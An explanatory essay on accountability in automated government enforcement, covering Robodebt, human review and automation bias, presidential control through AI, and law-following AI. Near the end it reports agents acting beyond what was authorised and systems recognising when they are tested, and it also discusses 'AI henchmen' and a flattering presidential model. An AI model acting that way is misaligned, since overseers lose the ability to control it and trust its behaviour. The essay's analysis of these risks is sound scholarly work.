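If the Australian department had applied only the rule parliament wrote, Robodebt could not have happened in that form. An annual total does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so the department would have had to obtain payslips or bank records, or drop the case. This is the best argument in either scandal for holding enforcers to the statute.

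In Australia, parliament already made the rules and the department was supposed to apply them. Automation would not have enforced that division by itself, because the department also wrote the system's instructions. A modern language model given the Act might have noticed that averaging income did not fit it, but the department's lawyers had already told officials this. Somebody outside the department needed to compare the instructions with the Act. The Ombudsman tried, but he depended on information from officials, one of whom misled him. Publishing the averaging formula in 2015 would probably have worked better, since anyone who tries it on a person who worked for half the year can see the flaw. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that governments make such rules available to independent experts.

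Putting Robodebt to parliament might not have protected everyone either, because members might have voted for income averaging. Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, wrote in the preface to her report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that anti-welfare rhetoric is "easy populism" and not confined to one party. But members would have had to defend the rule in public, and somebody would probably have asked about people who work for only part of the year.

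A division of roles would have done much less for the Dutch parents. On repayment, the tax authority was applying the law as the highest administrative court understood it. An automated system built to apply that law faithfully would have demanded the same 10,000 euros, even where a sympathetic official might have overlooked the missing 100. A model that followed precedent as closely as GPT-4o did in the simulated war crimes appeal would have kept applying the Council of State's harsh decisions until the court abandoned them.

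The Dutch risk model is a third kind of failure. The statute let the authority choose whom to check, and the authority chose a discriminatory criterion. Limiting the authority to applying the statute would not have helped, because the statute contained no selection rule. Parliament would have had to set one, or at least forbid using nationality as a criterion, and then someone would have had to check that the model complied.

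Australia's Royal Commission recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, and include any legal advice on the question when it goes to ministers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has carried out the inquiry's recommendations on the budget process. In 2015, the Cabinet committee would have learned from such a statement what it was approving, if the officials who wrote it were honest. A similar requirement would not have protected the Dutch parents, because the tax authority and the courts believed that existing law already required full repayment.

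## Reasons, appeal and human review: who answers for a decision

Australia needed a royal commission, an anti-corruption inquiry and years of litigation to work out who was responsible for Robodebt. A driver wrongly fined 80 euros needs an answer much sooner, and can't sensibly spend more than that to get it.

### The parts of accountability

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis showed discretion moving from caseworkers to system designers. Bovens later wrote a widely used definition of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines it as a relationship in which someone has to explain their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the person may face consequences.

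A wrongly fined driver needs an identifiable person or body that owes her an explanation, someone with the power to judge it, and some consequence if the explanation is inadequate. These depend on one another. An official who can't find out why the system issued the fine can't explain it to her, and a court that finds the mistake but can't order a refund is of little help.

Suppose a camera photographs a speeding car, and the program that reads number plates misreads a muddy 7 as a 1. The fine goes to a woman whose car was in her garage all day, and she asks who is responsible.

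| Who | What they did | What they can reply |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Allowed automated fines if an officer checks each one | The officer should have caught the mistake |
| Minister | Told the agency to send every fine within three days | Running the system is the agency's job |
| Agency | Bought the system and set it to propose a fine when it is at least 90% sure of the plate | The vendor's tests showed that it was accurate |
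| Vendor | Supplied the program, which was 91% sure of this plate | The contract requires a trained officer to check every match |
| Reviewing officer | Approved the fine after eight seconds | The screen showed a match, and 400 more cases were waiting |

All of these replies may be true. The legislators and the vendor rely on the officer, the officer relies on the vendor's program, and the agency relies on the vendor's tests.

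The agency has the weakest excuse, because it chose the vendor, set the 90% cut-off and decided how much time officers get. Even if the program's confidence levels are accurate, it will misread about one in eleven of the plates it reads with 91% confidence, just above the cut-off. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, argues that agencies should answer for their vendors' AI as well as their own. That seems right for the teacher, who has no contract with the vendor, whereas the agency does and can try to recover its losses.

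Blame can shift in the same way in real cases. In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, after facial recognition software identified her as a likely match. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges, although she had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, Vagle (2026) reports that the software's maker pointed to its requirement that trained officers corroborate every match. The West Fargo police admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on a partner agency's use of AI tools. They changed their policies and apologised for the effect on the community's trust, but did not apologise to Lipps.

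Responsibility may become harder to trace as AI agents do more of the work. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) imagines a city whose software sets its own intermediate goals for traffic, policing and spending, until no official can fully explain how it traded one against another. Santoro distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as failing to authorise a trade-off. Misreading a 7 is an administrative error, but the 90% cut-off is a political choice because it determines how many innocent people must defend themselves. Residents complain to elected officials, but the designers have already set the priorities.

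### What the teacher needs to contest her fine

She first needs to hear about the fine in time to object. American courts judge a notice by whether it tells people what the agency is deciding, what evidence it has and how it reaches its decisions. Citron found in *Technological Due Process* that benefits systems in California and Texas had cut people off without telling them beforehand.

The notice should then give the rule and the data, in this case the speed limit on that road, the measured speed, the photograph and the plate as the program read it. The teacher can use the photograph to show in a minute that the car isn't hers, instead of having to prove that she was somewhere else. A man whom a federal database wrongly matched to a child-support debt of $206,000 faced a similar task. According to Citron, he and his lawyer took more than two months to convince a California prosecutor's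 office of the mistake.

The reason in the notice should also be the actual reason for the decision. Speeding is a reason to fine somebody, but the agency fined the teacher because of a guess about mud. In *Cosby v. Ward* (1988), a federal appeals court found computer-generated notices to unemployed people deficient because they did not mention the rule of thumb the claimants had broken. The reasons a language model gives may not be what produced its answer, so a log of what the system did at each step is better evidence.

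Finally, she needs a tribunal that can look beyond her own case. If the program misreads muddy 7s, it has probably fined other people by mistake. Her appeal gets her 80 euros back, but people who don't appeal still pay, and the agency can keep using the program as long as it cancels the fines of those who complain. As Engstrom notes, individual appeals do little to fix systemic problems. A tribunal would do much more if it could order the agency to search its records for the same error, refund everyone affected and correct the program.

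### Technological due process

Citron uses the term "technological due process" for procedures meant to restore these protections. American agencies traditionally give people notice and a hearing when deciding individual cases, and let the public comment before making general rules. An automated system does both jobs at once, because its code settles what a rule means while applying it to someone, and it can easily end up without either set of safeguards.

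Hearings also work less well when a computer made the decision. A hearing officer who assumes that the system is right may ignore good evidence that it is wrong. Courts disqualify officers for personal ties to the parties, but not for trusting software too much. An expert who examined the code might change the officer's mind, but would be expensive.

Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, judges decide whether someone is entitled to an extra procedure like this by weighing what the person stands to lose, how much the procedure would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. Citron argues that judges will reach the wrong result for software if they apply this test one case at a time. Suppose a child has lost medical benefits worth $3,000, and an expert who charges $40,000 has a 50% chance of finding a faulty rule in the code.

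| Cases the judge counts | Expected benefit | Cost of the expert |
|---|---|---|
| This child only | 0.5 × $3,000 = $1,500 | $40,000 |
| All 2,000 children the faulty rule affected | 0.5 × 2,000 × $3,000 = $3,000,000 | $40,000 |

Correcting a program costs money once, and every later case benefits at almost no extra cost. Ordinary hearings cost money each time, which is partly why the Supreme Court refused in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975) to require full hearings before short school suspensions. A judge usually won't know in advance how many people a program's error affects, but the agency can often find out by searching its own records.

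Citron also wants systems to keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. Agencies would warn hearing officers that computers make mistakes, and require them to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer's answer. Agencies would also publish the source code and let the public comment on the design. Before launch and after every change of policy, they would test the system on scenarios written by independent experts.

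She wrote this in 2008, mostly about programs whose rules people had written by hand. Publishing the code would help the teacher less, because a plate reader's mistakes come largely from its training and can't be found by reading the program. Testing the plate reader on dirty plates would reveal them.

Someone outside the agency should help choose the tests, because agencies have more reason to look for some errors than others. Citron's example is the US no-fly list. If the algorithm misses a terrorist, officials will probably study it and fix it, but if it flags a four-year-old, they probably won't. Similarly, a traffic agency loses money when its cameras miss a speeding driver and gains money when a wrongly fined driver pays.

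### Whether automation undermines an agency's authority

Legislatures give agencies broad powers partly because agencies have expert staff and can respond quickly when conditions change. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, argue that an agency loses both advantages when it automates, which weakens much of the case for its authority. They think agencies should still adopt technology, but only where it strengthens the reasons for having an agency.

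Colorado's benefits system illustrates this concern. Newspapers reported on the unlawful rule that denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer, yet the state took about two years to correct it. An agency with better staff and a better contract could have fixed the code in a day for every patient at once, which is faster than retraining a thousand caseworkers. So the argument is strongest against agencies that can't understand or change the systems they buy.

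It also assumes that authority comes from expertise. Stone and Mittelstadt object in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that much writing on automated decisions confuses legitimacy with other merits, such as accuracy, fairness or efficiency. They assess legitimacy by consent, reasons the public could accept, and democratic authorisation. By that standard, a very accurate speed-camera system might still lack authority if no legislature had approved it. Approval would answer part of the complaint about who had the right to use the system, though it wouldn't make a bad system good.

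Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful. He thinks algorithms might serve democratic institutions more faithfully than officials do, although an automated state could also be less empathetic. People can check whether algorithms are more faithful only if the system keeps good records.

### Fuller records than officials leave

A patrol officer who lets a driver off usually leaves no record, whereas a camera system can record every car it measured, every fine it proposed and every fine an official cancelled. Engstrom therefore thinks automation could make enforcement more open than it was when scattered officials built cases on their own. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, the Supreme Court was reluctant to review decisions not to enforce the law, partly because such decisions give a judge nothing definite to examine. An algorithm applies a single set of criteria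 that a judge can examine, and its records can reveal error rates and patterns that nobody could have reconstructed from officers' memories.

Human decisions can vary enormously without such records. Engstrom mentions that some judges in the American disability benefits system grant 10% of claims and others 90%. The Social Security Administration has developed software that checks judges' draft decisions for errors, though a judge still signs the decision.

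But the Colorado and Texas benefits systems kept no audit trails, so people who lost benefits couldn't find out which facts and rules the decisions were based on. The law can also keep people from seeing records that do exist. According to Engstrom, almost any challenge to an agency's use of an algorithm to choose enforcement targets would fail under current American doctrine. The target usually has to wait until the enforcement action ends and then contest the result. Much of the secrecy that critics blame on AI therefore results from legal choices that legislators could change.

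Engstrom warns against changing it carelessly. Publishing every detail of how an agency picks its targets would help people evade it, and if only automated systems had to meet strict new standards, agencies might keep using worse manual systems. Neither worry applies to the teacher's request. Showing her the photograph and the plate reading after the fact wouldn't help drivers evade enforcement.

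### How well human review works

Governments often answer concerns about automated decisions by promising that a person will check the system's output against the evidence and correct any errors. This can work. The Modesto police officer who checked suspected red-light violations looked at the pictures himself and had only a few dozen to review each morning.

Reviewers often defer to the computer instead. Psychologists call this automation bias, accepting a computer's suggestion rather than looking for evidence oneself. Citron cites research in which people relied on automated answers even when they suspected a malfunction. Staff who come to see themselves as data processors also lose the motivation to learn the rules, and eventually the ability to spot a mistake. The teacher's reviewing officer had only eight seconds, which was too little time to check the decision.

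Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured the effect in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students who had it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

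In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a larger test, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. The participants weren't officials imposing penalties, but a government's human reviewers could also fail to catch a biased selection rule.

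Records from real agencies are also discouraging. Colorado's eligibility workers reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions, yet the system made as many as 11,000 errors a month. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications and 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases. In Texas, where workers also checked the results, a 2007 audit found wrong decisions in four of six food stamp test cases. Citron concludes that having a person finalise the decision made little practical difference.

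Automation bias explains only part of what happened in Colorado. Reviewers there knew about many of the errors but had no power to correct the code. They typed in fictitious data to get the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds.

The best evidence in favour of review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave them wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff had other information about the family to compare it with. Engstrom explains that the county also withholds the scores from the caseworkers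 who later visit homes, so that the prediction can't influence what they observe.

An agency could test its reviewers by adding known errors to their work. If it mixed 200 deliberately misread plates into a month's cases and officers caught 60, it would know that about 70% of such mistakes get through. The share of outputs that reviewers reject is less informative. Staff at Polish job centres changed a program's classification of unemployed people in only 0.58% of cases, according to the digital rights group Panoptykon. They may have deferred to the program, or they may have thought it was nearly always right.

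Ben Green makes the most thorough case against relying on human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight they require. He also thinks such policies do harm, because they make flawed systems look safe and shift blame onto the reviewers. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the job and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency used the algorithm. Allegheny County suggests that some agencies could meet this standard, but most of the policies Green examined didn't require them to try.

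### Human review at Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security is keeping several of its tools out of a stricter legal category by promising human review. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include a risk assessment, staff training and a chance for affected people to appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

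The budget office presumes that some kinds of AI are high-impact. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) reports that DHS rejected this label for several immigration enforcement tools, arguing that its staff don't fully rely on the output when they act. The article is an opinion piece, and Froude is an analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group that opposes many of the administration's policies.

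Froude's main example is a surveillance tower that scans the border, assesses whether an object is likely to be a person and alerts agents. The department says in its inventory that the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

She goes too far in claiming that nobody can review an AI's output independently after seeing it, since the staff in Allegheny County often did. The department also has a point about the tower, because agents who arrive can see for themselves whether they have found a person or a cow. But they never see what the tower didn't flag, and they wouldn't have gone there without the alert. That makes the alert a main reason for the encounter, even if the agents make their own decisions once they arrive. The budget office's wording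 covers any output that is "a" principal basis, so an output can qualify even when a human makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice similarly looked at how heavily the bank relied on SCHUFA's credit scores.

The department avoids having to provide risk assessments and appeals by asserting that its reviewers make the decisions. Those assessments and appeals are among the best ways to discover whether the reviewers are catching mistakes.

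American administrative law could create the same temptation. Engstrom suggests that agencies should have to invite public comment on an algorithm that dictates decisions, but not on one that only advises officials who can really overrule it. The distinction is sensible if somebody checks how often officials overrule the algorithm. Otherwise, an agency could avoid public comment by adding a person to click "approve".

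### Whether an automated letter is a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to decide what a letter from an agency means when no person has thought it through.

Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $821,762.75 in tax and roughly $344,000 in interest, and had asked it to cancel the interest. In December 2014 he received a letter accepting a lump sum of $839,115.43, which supposedly included the interest but was only about $17,000 more than the tax alone. The letter was unsigned but had the Deputy Commissioner's name at the bottom. According to Accountants Daily, an officer had generated it from a bulk template and couldn't change its text or interest calculation. Pintarich paid the lump sum, but in May 2016 the office decided to cancel only part of the interest. He argued that the office had already cancelled all of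 it in the letter.

The taxpayer lost his appeal. Two of the three judges held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Nobody at the tax office had considered whether to cancel the interest, so the letter did not express a decision, whatever its wording suggested. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the legal concept of a decision had to keep up with how agencies now make decisions. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

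The majority had some reason for caution, because if every computer-generated letter bound the government, a software fault could cancel the debts of thousands of people overnight. But taxpayers cannot know whether anyone thought about a letter before it went out, and they have to rely on what it appears to promise. A senior tax officer called the office's position "a bad look", and a later article on the case, *‘It is a bad look’*, took its title from that remark.

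The ruling could also cause trouble for automated penalties. Under the main Australian statute on judicial review, courts review "decisions", so an agency might argue that a court cannot review a fine nobody considered, because it is not a decision. The person fined could reply that if the law requires an official to decide, and no official did, the fine is invalid. *Deliberation and automation*, another article on the case, calls for a more flexible and modern interpretation of "decision".

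Parliament can remove the uncertainty by making someone responsible for what the computer does. Australia's social security legislation lets the head of the department use computer programs to make decisions, and treats each of those decisions as the head's own. A similar clause in a speeding law would give the teacher a named official to take to court, although that official would still need the photograph and the system's records to explain why she got the fine.

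## Who controls the enforcing system

Parliament can make a named official answerable for every automated fine without specifying who instructs the system. After parliament sets the speed limit and the maximum fine, the executive (the president or ministers, and the agencies under them) runs the cameras and the software.

Suppose a mayor who is up for re-election controls a city's speed cameras. He has the speed that triggers a fine raised to 65 km/h in districts that voted for him and lowered to 51 everywhere else. Every driver who is fined was over the limit, and no fine exceeds the statutory maximum. The mayor has still chosen who pays, even though the legislature made the law and a machine applied it. To do the same with human police officers, he would need many of them to cooperate, and any of them could refuse, stall, resign or call a newspaper. With an automated system, he may need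 only the person who can change the settings.

### What officials can do with an order

In September 1972, White House counsel John Dean gave the head of the IRS, Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of people linked to George McGovern, who was running against President Richard Nixon. Dean wanted the IRS to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, and the two agreed to do nothing. Walters locked the list in a safe and gave it to congressional investigators the following year. Some of the people on it had presumably made mistakes on their tax returns, so audits could have passed for ordinary enforcement.

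Resigning is a weaker check, because a replacement may obey. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused and left office. The next official in line carried out the order. But the departures alerted the public, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new special prosecutor.

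Officials can also stall. Rozenshtein, who used to work at the US Justice Department, describes civil servants who slow down directives, misinterpret them or quietly resist. A few weeks' delay can give a court time to step in or a leader time to reconsider. But delay can also protect an injustice, as it did when school officials in the American South used it to resist desegregation for more than a decade after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954.

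Officials who report abuses can do more than stop a single order. O'Keefe and colleagues list scandals that became public because insiders spoke up, including the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq.

The law supports some of this resistance. In America it protects civil servants who refuse to break it, and those who do break it may face prosecution under a later president. Soldiers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, as Pam Bondi argued in a 2024 Supreme Court brief before she became Donald Trump's attorney general. TribLive reported on the brief in 2025, when the administration was attacking six Democratic lawmakers for saying much the same thing in a video.

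In 1998 Congress made it a crime for the president, White House staff and most cabinet members to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. An IRS employee who receives such a request has to report it to the Treasury's inspector general for tax. This protection relies on a person receiving the request. It also covers only requests about particular taxpayers, so it might not apply to an instruction to change the rule for choosing whom to audit, even if the new rule selected the same people.

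### A president's preferences in every decision

Harry Truman predicted in 1952 that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen". Rozenshtein thinks AI could solve this problem. Under the theory of the unitary executive, which the Supreme Court increasingly accepts, the US Constitution gives the president control over the whole executive branch, but one person can't supervise its nearly three million employees. Rozenshtein argues that this practical obstacle has limited presidents more than the Constitution has.

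His solution, offered as a warning, is an AI model that acts as the president's "cognitive proxy". Developers would train it on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would then use the model to check whether every memo and recommendation fits the president's priorities. The model could produce a presidential opinion on matters the president has never thought about, such as wetland permits or labels for organic food. White House staff would keep it accurate by occasionally showing the president a sample of its decisions and correcting the model.

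Memos are only a small part of the executive branch's work. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Goldsmith recorded in December 2025, Rozenshtein estimates that individual decisions about benefits, taxes and immigration make up about 99% of what the branch does by volume. He says it would already be fairly easy to build a model that scores every asylum application, and that a president could tune it to reject or accept nearly everyone.

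Suppose such a model scores 10,000 applications from 0 to 100, with the scores spread evenly, and approves the 4,000 that score above 60. If someone in the White House raises the cut-off to 90, the model approves only 1,000, and that one change denies protection to 3,000 people. A president who wanted the same result from human officers would have to persuade hundreds of them, and some would object that the asylum statute had not changed.

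There is little evidence that anyone has started building such a system. In his October 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein cited the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team set up by Trump, as a real example. He said DOGE had used an AI model to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation, and later used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Six weeks later, he told Goldsmith that he was relying on press reports and did not know how far DOGE had got.

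Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, doubts that a model could learn a president's preferences so well. He cites an incident in September 2025, when the US military struck a boat near Venezuela and then struck it again. Trump said he would not have wanted the second strike, but Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have ordered it. If a scholar of the presidency and the president himself disagree about what the president wants, a model will have trouble too. Rozenshtein replies that a model only has to follow the president's wishes more closely than the current bureaucracy does. He expects it to make the most difference in minor decisions that no political appointee is watching, which would include most fines and inspections.

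DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, disagrees with Rozenshtein in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, a reply published by Lawfare. He expects presidents to gain more power from information flowing up to the Oval Office than from preferences flowing down to the agencies. He imagines a single private model for the president, connected to separate agents for defence, the Treasury and other subjects, each with its own classified and unclassified data. Most current limits on government AI come from executive orders or agency directives, which do not legally bind the president.

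For enforcement, giving the president a model that could search every agency's files would work well with putting a model inside each agency. The president would learn which inspectors were being lenient, and the agencies' models could then overrule them. DiNapoli also raises the possibility that presidents would simply defer to their own model, or that it would flatter them. If so, the president might control the enforcing system only nominally.

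### Four risks of an obedient system

O'Keefe and colleagues identify four ways AI could weaken existing checks on the executive. The first is that AI systems would resist less than human officials. An agent has no career, conscience or fear of prison unless somebody designs it to behave as if it did. An agent that received Dean's list would by default add the names to the audit queue.

Leaks would also become rarer, because developers would have to build government systems to keep secrets. O'Keefe and colleagues think officials might therefore give AI their most controversial tasks. An automated system's records might reveal abuses that leaks would have exposed, but the executive holds those records, and outsiders usually have to know about an abuse before asking for them.

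AI could act faster than courts can stop it. Suppose an agency tells its system at midnight to suspend 20,000 driving licences. The system could finish before any judge had read a complaint. People who needed to drive to work the next morning would have to seek compensation afterwards, which is hard to get from a government. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring a delay between a decision and its effect. Traffic fines already have such a delay, which gives drivers time to object before paying.

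The last risk is that people might not know the government was responsible for an AI system's actions. A police officer usually has a badge, but an AI system could act online without identifying itself. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of someone hacking a rival politician. The risk hardly matters for speeding fines, because the agency has to identify itself to collect the money, but it could matter a great deal for covert investigations.

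### The case for obedience

Goldsmith asks why greater presidential control would be bad, given that voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. Suppose voters choose a government that promises stricter enforcement of speed limits near schools. If traffic officials dislike the policy and delay it for four years, the voters don't get what they chose. Automated enforcement would let the government keep its promise, and voters would know whom to blame if they disliked the result.

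In reply, Rozenshtein suggests imagining the same power in the other party's hands, since each new president could reverse the whole executive branch's policy at once. He also thinks a balance among the president, Congress and the civil service may express what the public wants better than one election winner can. Goldsmith objects to calling strong presidential control a dictatorship if the president is elected and the AI obeys the law.

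Goldsmith's argument is convincing for lawful, general policies that leaders announce openly. Unelected officials have little claim to overrule such a policy just because they would have preferred another. But Walters refused to use tax audits against the president's opponents. Voters had not chosen that policy, and winning an election does not give anyone a right to carry it out. Congress is elected too, so a president who uses software to apply a statute in ways it forbids is overriding other elected politicians.

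The answer also depends on the constitution. In a parliamentary system, a majority of legislators can usually remove a government that misuses its enforcement system. A US president has a fixed term, and Congress can remove one only through impeachment and conviction, which it has never done. An obedient executive is therefore riskier in the United States, at least in principle, although a prime minister with a loyal majority may be just as hard to remove.

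### How law-following AI would work

Goldsmith's argument requires AI that obeys both the law and the president. *Law-Following AI* proposes building such agents and contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so benefits the person they work for and the risk is acceptable. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the idea comes from the law of agency, which assumes that human agents have to obey the law whatever their employers tell them.

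People harmed by an AI system's illegal act may not be able to get compensation by suing the government afterwards, which is a good reason to prevent the act. *Law-Following AI* describes a hypothetical prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine as a punishment, and the prisoner permanently loses some of his sight. He can sue the warden under an American civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system running the prison did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not a "person" under the statute. The medical staff would not be liable either, because they acted on a forged note. In some states the government is also immune, so the prisoner would get nothing.

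Before carrying out an order, a law-following agent would check whether the action was likely to break any of the laws it has to follow, which might not include every law. *Law-Following AI* gives priority to the constitution, the central parts of criminal law and basic rules on compensating people for harm, and treats jaywalking as much less important. For an enforcement agent, the list would also have to include the statute it enforces and the rules on notice, evidence and appeal.

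The agent then needs a way to find out what the law requires. If it relied on its own reading, it might act on a very unusual one. *Law-Following AI* favors having the agent predict how a court would rule. American federal judges do something similar when they must apply state law on a point the state's courts have not settled. The agent would have to predict an honest ruling, without counting on bribed judges, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon. But many legal limits on the executive are never tested in court, so there may be few rulings to base a prediction on.

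The designers would also have to choose between a law's text and its purpose, as with the park ban. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) leaves that choice open. Some of the more than forty scholars at the workshop worried that giving AI systems legal duties would draw attention away from the systems' developers.

An agent will often be unsure whether an order is legal. If it refuses whenever it has any doubt, the agency can't do its work, and if it refuses only when it is certain, it will carry out many illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* accepts that agents may need to run some legal risk, and suggests that they consult human lawyers in hard cases. An agent that puts the chance that an order is illegal at 30% will refuse if its cut-off is 10% and obey if its cut-off is 50%. Someone has to set that cut-off, and it should probably be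 lower for irreversible actions, such as destroying evidence, than for a fine that the agency can refund.

Court orders raise a similar problem. If a judge orders a city to stop issuing fines from a faulty camera, a law-following agent should comply because the order is binding, whereas a henchman will comply only if disobeying could get the mayor into trouble. The law-following agent would need to check that the order covered this camera, that no higher court had suspended it and that it was genuine, since otherwise anyone with a convincing forgery could switch off the cameras. O'Keefe and colleagues, in their article on the executive branch, list automatic compliance with court orders as a question for research, so government agents may not comply by default.

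Even a perfect law-following agent would obey an order to fine every driver doing 51, because full enforcement of a valid speed limit is usually legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* calls obedience to law only a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI. The mayor's two thresholds would be a harder case. Punishing people for how their district voted is illegal in many countries, but the agent would be given only a list of streets and two numbers, while a human official might have heard the mayor explain why he chose those streets.

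### An executive that supplies its own legal opinions

Executive agencies in the United States get much of their legal advice from the Department of Justice's *Office of Legal Counsel* (OLC), which also advises the president. The president can adopt a reading of the law that binds the whole executive branch. Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* calls the president "the Supreme Court for the executive branch". It says that legal review often constrains presidents, but that government lawyers are often under pressure to find a way to approve what the president wants.

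A dispute over White House records is a good test for law-following AI. The Presidential Records Act, passed after Watergate, makes presidential records public property and requires the White House to preserve them. DiNapoli expected the Act to cover some of the records a presidential AI model would generate. In April 2026, a few months after his article appeared, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Act unconstitutional and advised that Trump did not have to comply, according to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026). Gary Stern, the longtime general counsel of the National Archives, found the opinion "astounding", according to an article in Lawfare.

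On 20 May, federal judge John Bates held that the Act was "likely constitutional" and ordered most staff in the president's executive office to comply from 26 May. Suppose an official in an office covered by the order had told an AI agent to delete a set of records.

| Whose reading the agent uses | After the OLC opinion | Once the court order applies |
|---|---|---|
| The OLC's | Deletes the records | Deletes them, unless it also has to obey court orders |
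| Its prediction of a court's ruling | Refuses if it expects judges to uphold the Act | Refuses |
| Its own | Depends on the model | Depends on the model, unless it also has to obey court orders |

An agent that follows the OLC's interpretation of the law does little to check the president, because the president's lawyers can change what it treats as legal. An agent that predicts court rulings is better, although in April it would have had to disagree with the Justice Department before any judge had ruled on the opinion. A cautious agent could keep the records until a court ruled, since keeping them for two months does little harm and deleting them might be permanent.

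A president might object that such an agent takes over his power to interpret the law for the executive branch. *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether the Constitution lets Congress require the executive to use agents that sometimes reject the president's interpretation. Rozenshtein adds that the president would also control how the executive carried out such a law. In practice, whoever writes the agent's instructions could tell it to treat OLC opinions as final, and nobody outside the government might find out.

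Giving judges the last word is also risky, because if every government AI agent follows court rulings instantly, one trial judge with unusual views could change how the whole government behaves. *Law-Following AI* suggests sending such cases to panels of trial judges chosen at random from around the country. A panel would be slower than a single judge, but one person's mistake would be less likely to spread to every agency.

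### What the arguments assume about the technology

Writers on presidential control assume that AI agents will follow instructions, and writers on law-following AI assume that developers can make them obey the law. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their most capable agents did things nobody had authorised. These cases weaken both assumptions, because an agent that ignores the limits of its task might also disobey a president or a statute, and elected politicians would then not control it.

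Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein whether his argument assumes that researchers have solved this problem. Rozenshtein replied that AI only has to be more obedient than people, which he admitted was still a significant assumption. That assumption is most plausible for narrow jobs. A program that can only score asylum applications has few ways to exceed its authority, while an agent with access to several government databases has many.

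*Law-Following AI* is mainly about agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. It acknowledged in 2025 that these did not exist yet. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and models have become much better at legal reasoning. According to the workshop proceedings, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while its o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But a model can correctly identify an order as illegal and still carry it out. Tests before deployment may not reveal this because, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* notes, some systems can recognise when they are being tested.

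Governments may also be slow to adopt the technology. Goldsmith is very sceptical that the US government could build a presidential oracle within three to five years, and Rozenshtein agrees that it could not do so across the whole government. O'Keefe and colleagues write that AI has yet to transform how the executive branch works. The near-term danger is therefore smaller than that of a fully automated executive, but it is still serious because a president or mayor could take control of one scoring system or one set of cameras with existing technology.

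### A state that needs fewer people

Citizens might lose influence even if no leader abuses the system. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and work in the police and army. If AI does most of this work, and most tax revenue comes from AI-run businesses, governments will have less reason to listen to their citizens.

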